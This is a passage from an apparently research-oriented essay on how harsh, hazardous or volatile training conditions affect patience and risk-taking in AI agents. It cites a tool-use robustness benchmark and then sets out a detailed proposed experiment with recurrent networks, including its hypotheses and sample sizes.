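Language models provide similar evidence. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on tasks that required calling a software tool. When the first call returned an error, such as a timeout, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average. Misleading tool names and descriptions of cost or speed reduced it by about 40 points. The researchers then trained a small model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed calls.

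| Training of the small model | Accuracy on clean tasks | Accuracy on disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks only | 63.8% | 40.4% |
| Half clean, half disturbed | 65.8% | 46.1% |
| Disturbed tasks only | 64.3% | 46.3% |

The model trained only on disturbed tasks also persisted more after failed calls, although its training included none. The number of times it gave up without calling the tool again fell from 380 to about 240. We would expect the opposite if harsh training made agents take quick gains and quit. However, retrying was always the right response in this test. The same persistence could waste time where some services stay down, and it isn't strictly a measure of patience.

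The argument against harshness is that it can teach habits that suit training but not use, as with the car that crawls along dry roads. The results in the table suggest mixing in clean tasks as a compromise, since the model that saw them half of the time gained almost as much robustness as the one that never did. A designer can reduce the remaining risk by giving the agent memory, making dangers visible in training where they will be visible in use, and keeping hidden odds realistic. If the real odds are unknown and failure would be serious, some excess caution may be worthwhile.

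### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how these influences affect patience and risk taking while holding γ and the amount of data fixed. Such experiments could start with small recurrent networks like those of Lange and Sprekeler, which take little compute to train.

During training, each network would face three kinds of choice. It could take 6 now or a larger reward after 1 to 40 steps. If it took the 6, it would have to sit out the delay anyway, so it couldn't gain by fitting in more choices. It would also choose between sure rewards and gambles with stated odds, and between unlabelled arms whose payoffs it had to learn. Combining two levels of each of four conditions gives 16 training environments:

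- **Average reward:** all rewards are at full size or half size.
- **Hazard:** the chance that the episode ends is 0% or 2% per step.
- **Noise:** delayed rewards and arms pay exact amounts, or amounts with random scatter that averages zero.
- **Volatility:** delayed rewards and arms pay a steady average, or switch unpredictably between half and one and a half times that average.

Every network would train with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. Lange and Sprekeler raised γ from 0.4 to 0.999 while training their bandit networks, so researchers using their method would have to keep γ fixed instead. Researchers should also train all networks for the same number of steps, because a hazard makes episodes shorter. Episodes would stop after 200 steps, but value estimates would still include the rewards expected after that point. Where rewards are halved, the training bonus for varied choices should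 be halved too, or those networks would choose more randomly.

Even when networks train for the same number of steps, those trained with a hazard get less experience of long delays. A seventeenth environment would separate the effect of this missing experience from the effect of losing future rewards. It would cut episodes short as often as the hazard does, but the network's value estimates would still include the rewards expected after each cut. Two more environments would mix safe and hazardous episodes, one with a signal that distinguishes them and one without.

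The researchers would then freeze the weights and test every network in the same safe, stable, noise-free environment, presenting each pair of options in both orders. To measure patience, they would find the immediate reward that a network values the same as a reward of 10 after 20 steps. This would be 8.2 for a network that discounts only by a γ of 0.99, and 5.5 for one that also expects a 2% hazard per step. To measure risk preference, they would offer gambles with stated odds, as well as a choice between two unlabelled arms, one steady and one variable, with equal averages and no threshold to reach.

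| Hypothesis | Immediate equivalent of the delayed 10 | Gambles with stated odds | Unlabelled arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular version of life-history theory | Lower after every harsh or unpredictable condition | More gambling | More gambling |
| Networks retain an expected hazard | 5.5 after hazardous training, 8.2 otherwise | No change | No change |
| Volatility teaches fast learning, which causes caution | No change | No change | Less use of the variable arm after volatile training |
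| Hazard leaves too little data on delays | Equally low after the hazard and after the artificial cuts | No change | No change |
| Networks respond only to present conditions | 8.2 after all training | No change | No change |

Further training in the safe environment would show how quickly any differences fade. All networks share the same discount factor γ, so lasting impatience would have to come from what they had learned to expect.

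Lange and Sprekeler found that identical training near a sharp transition can produce two distinct kinds of behaviour, so the number of networks trained in each environment matters. Their main comparison used five networks per setting. If 30% of networks acquire a habit, a group of five will include no network with that habit 17% of the time. To detect a rise from 30% to 50% between two environments, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, researchers need about 93 networks in each. To detect a rise from 45% to 55%, they need about 390 in each.

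A hundred networks per environment would therefore be a reasonable minimum, or 1,900 in all. Researchers could then estimate each main effect in the 16 basic environments by comparing 800 networks with 800 others, enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. Lange and Sprekeler's networks each took between 20 minutes and 5 hours to train on ordinary processors, so a cluster that trained 100 at a time could finish in about four days. The researchers should use the same 100 sets of starting weights in every environment and publish the full spread of results as well as the averages.
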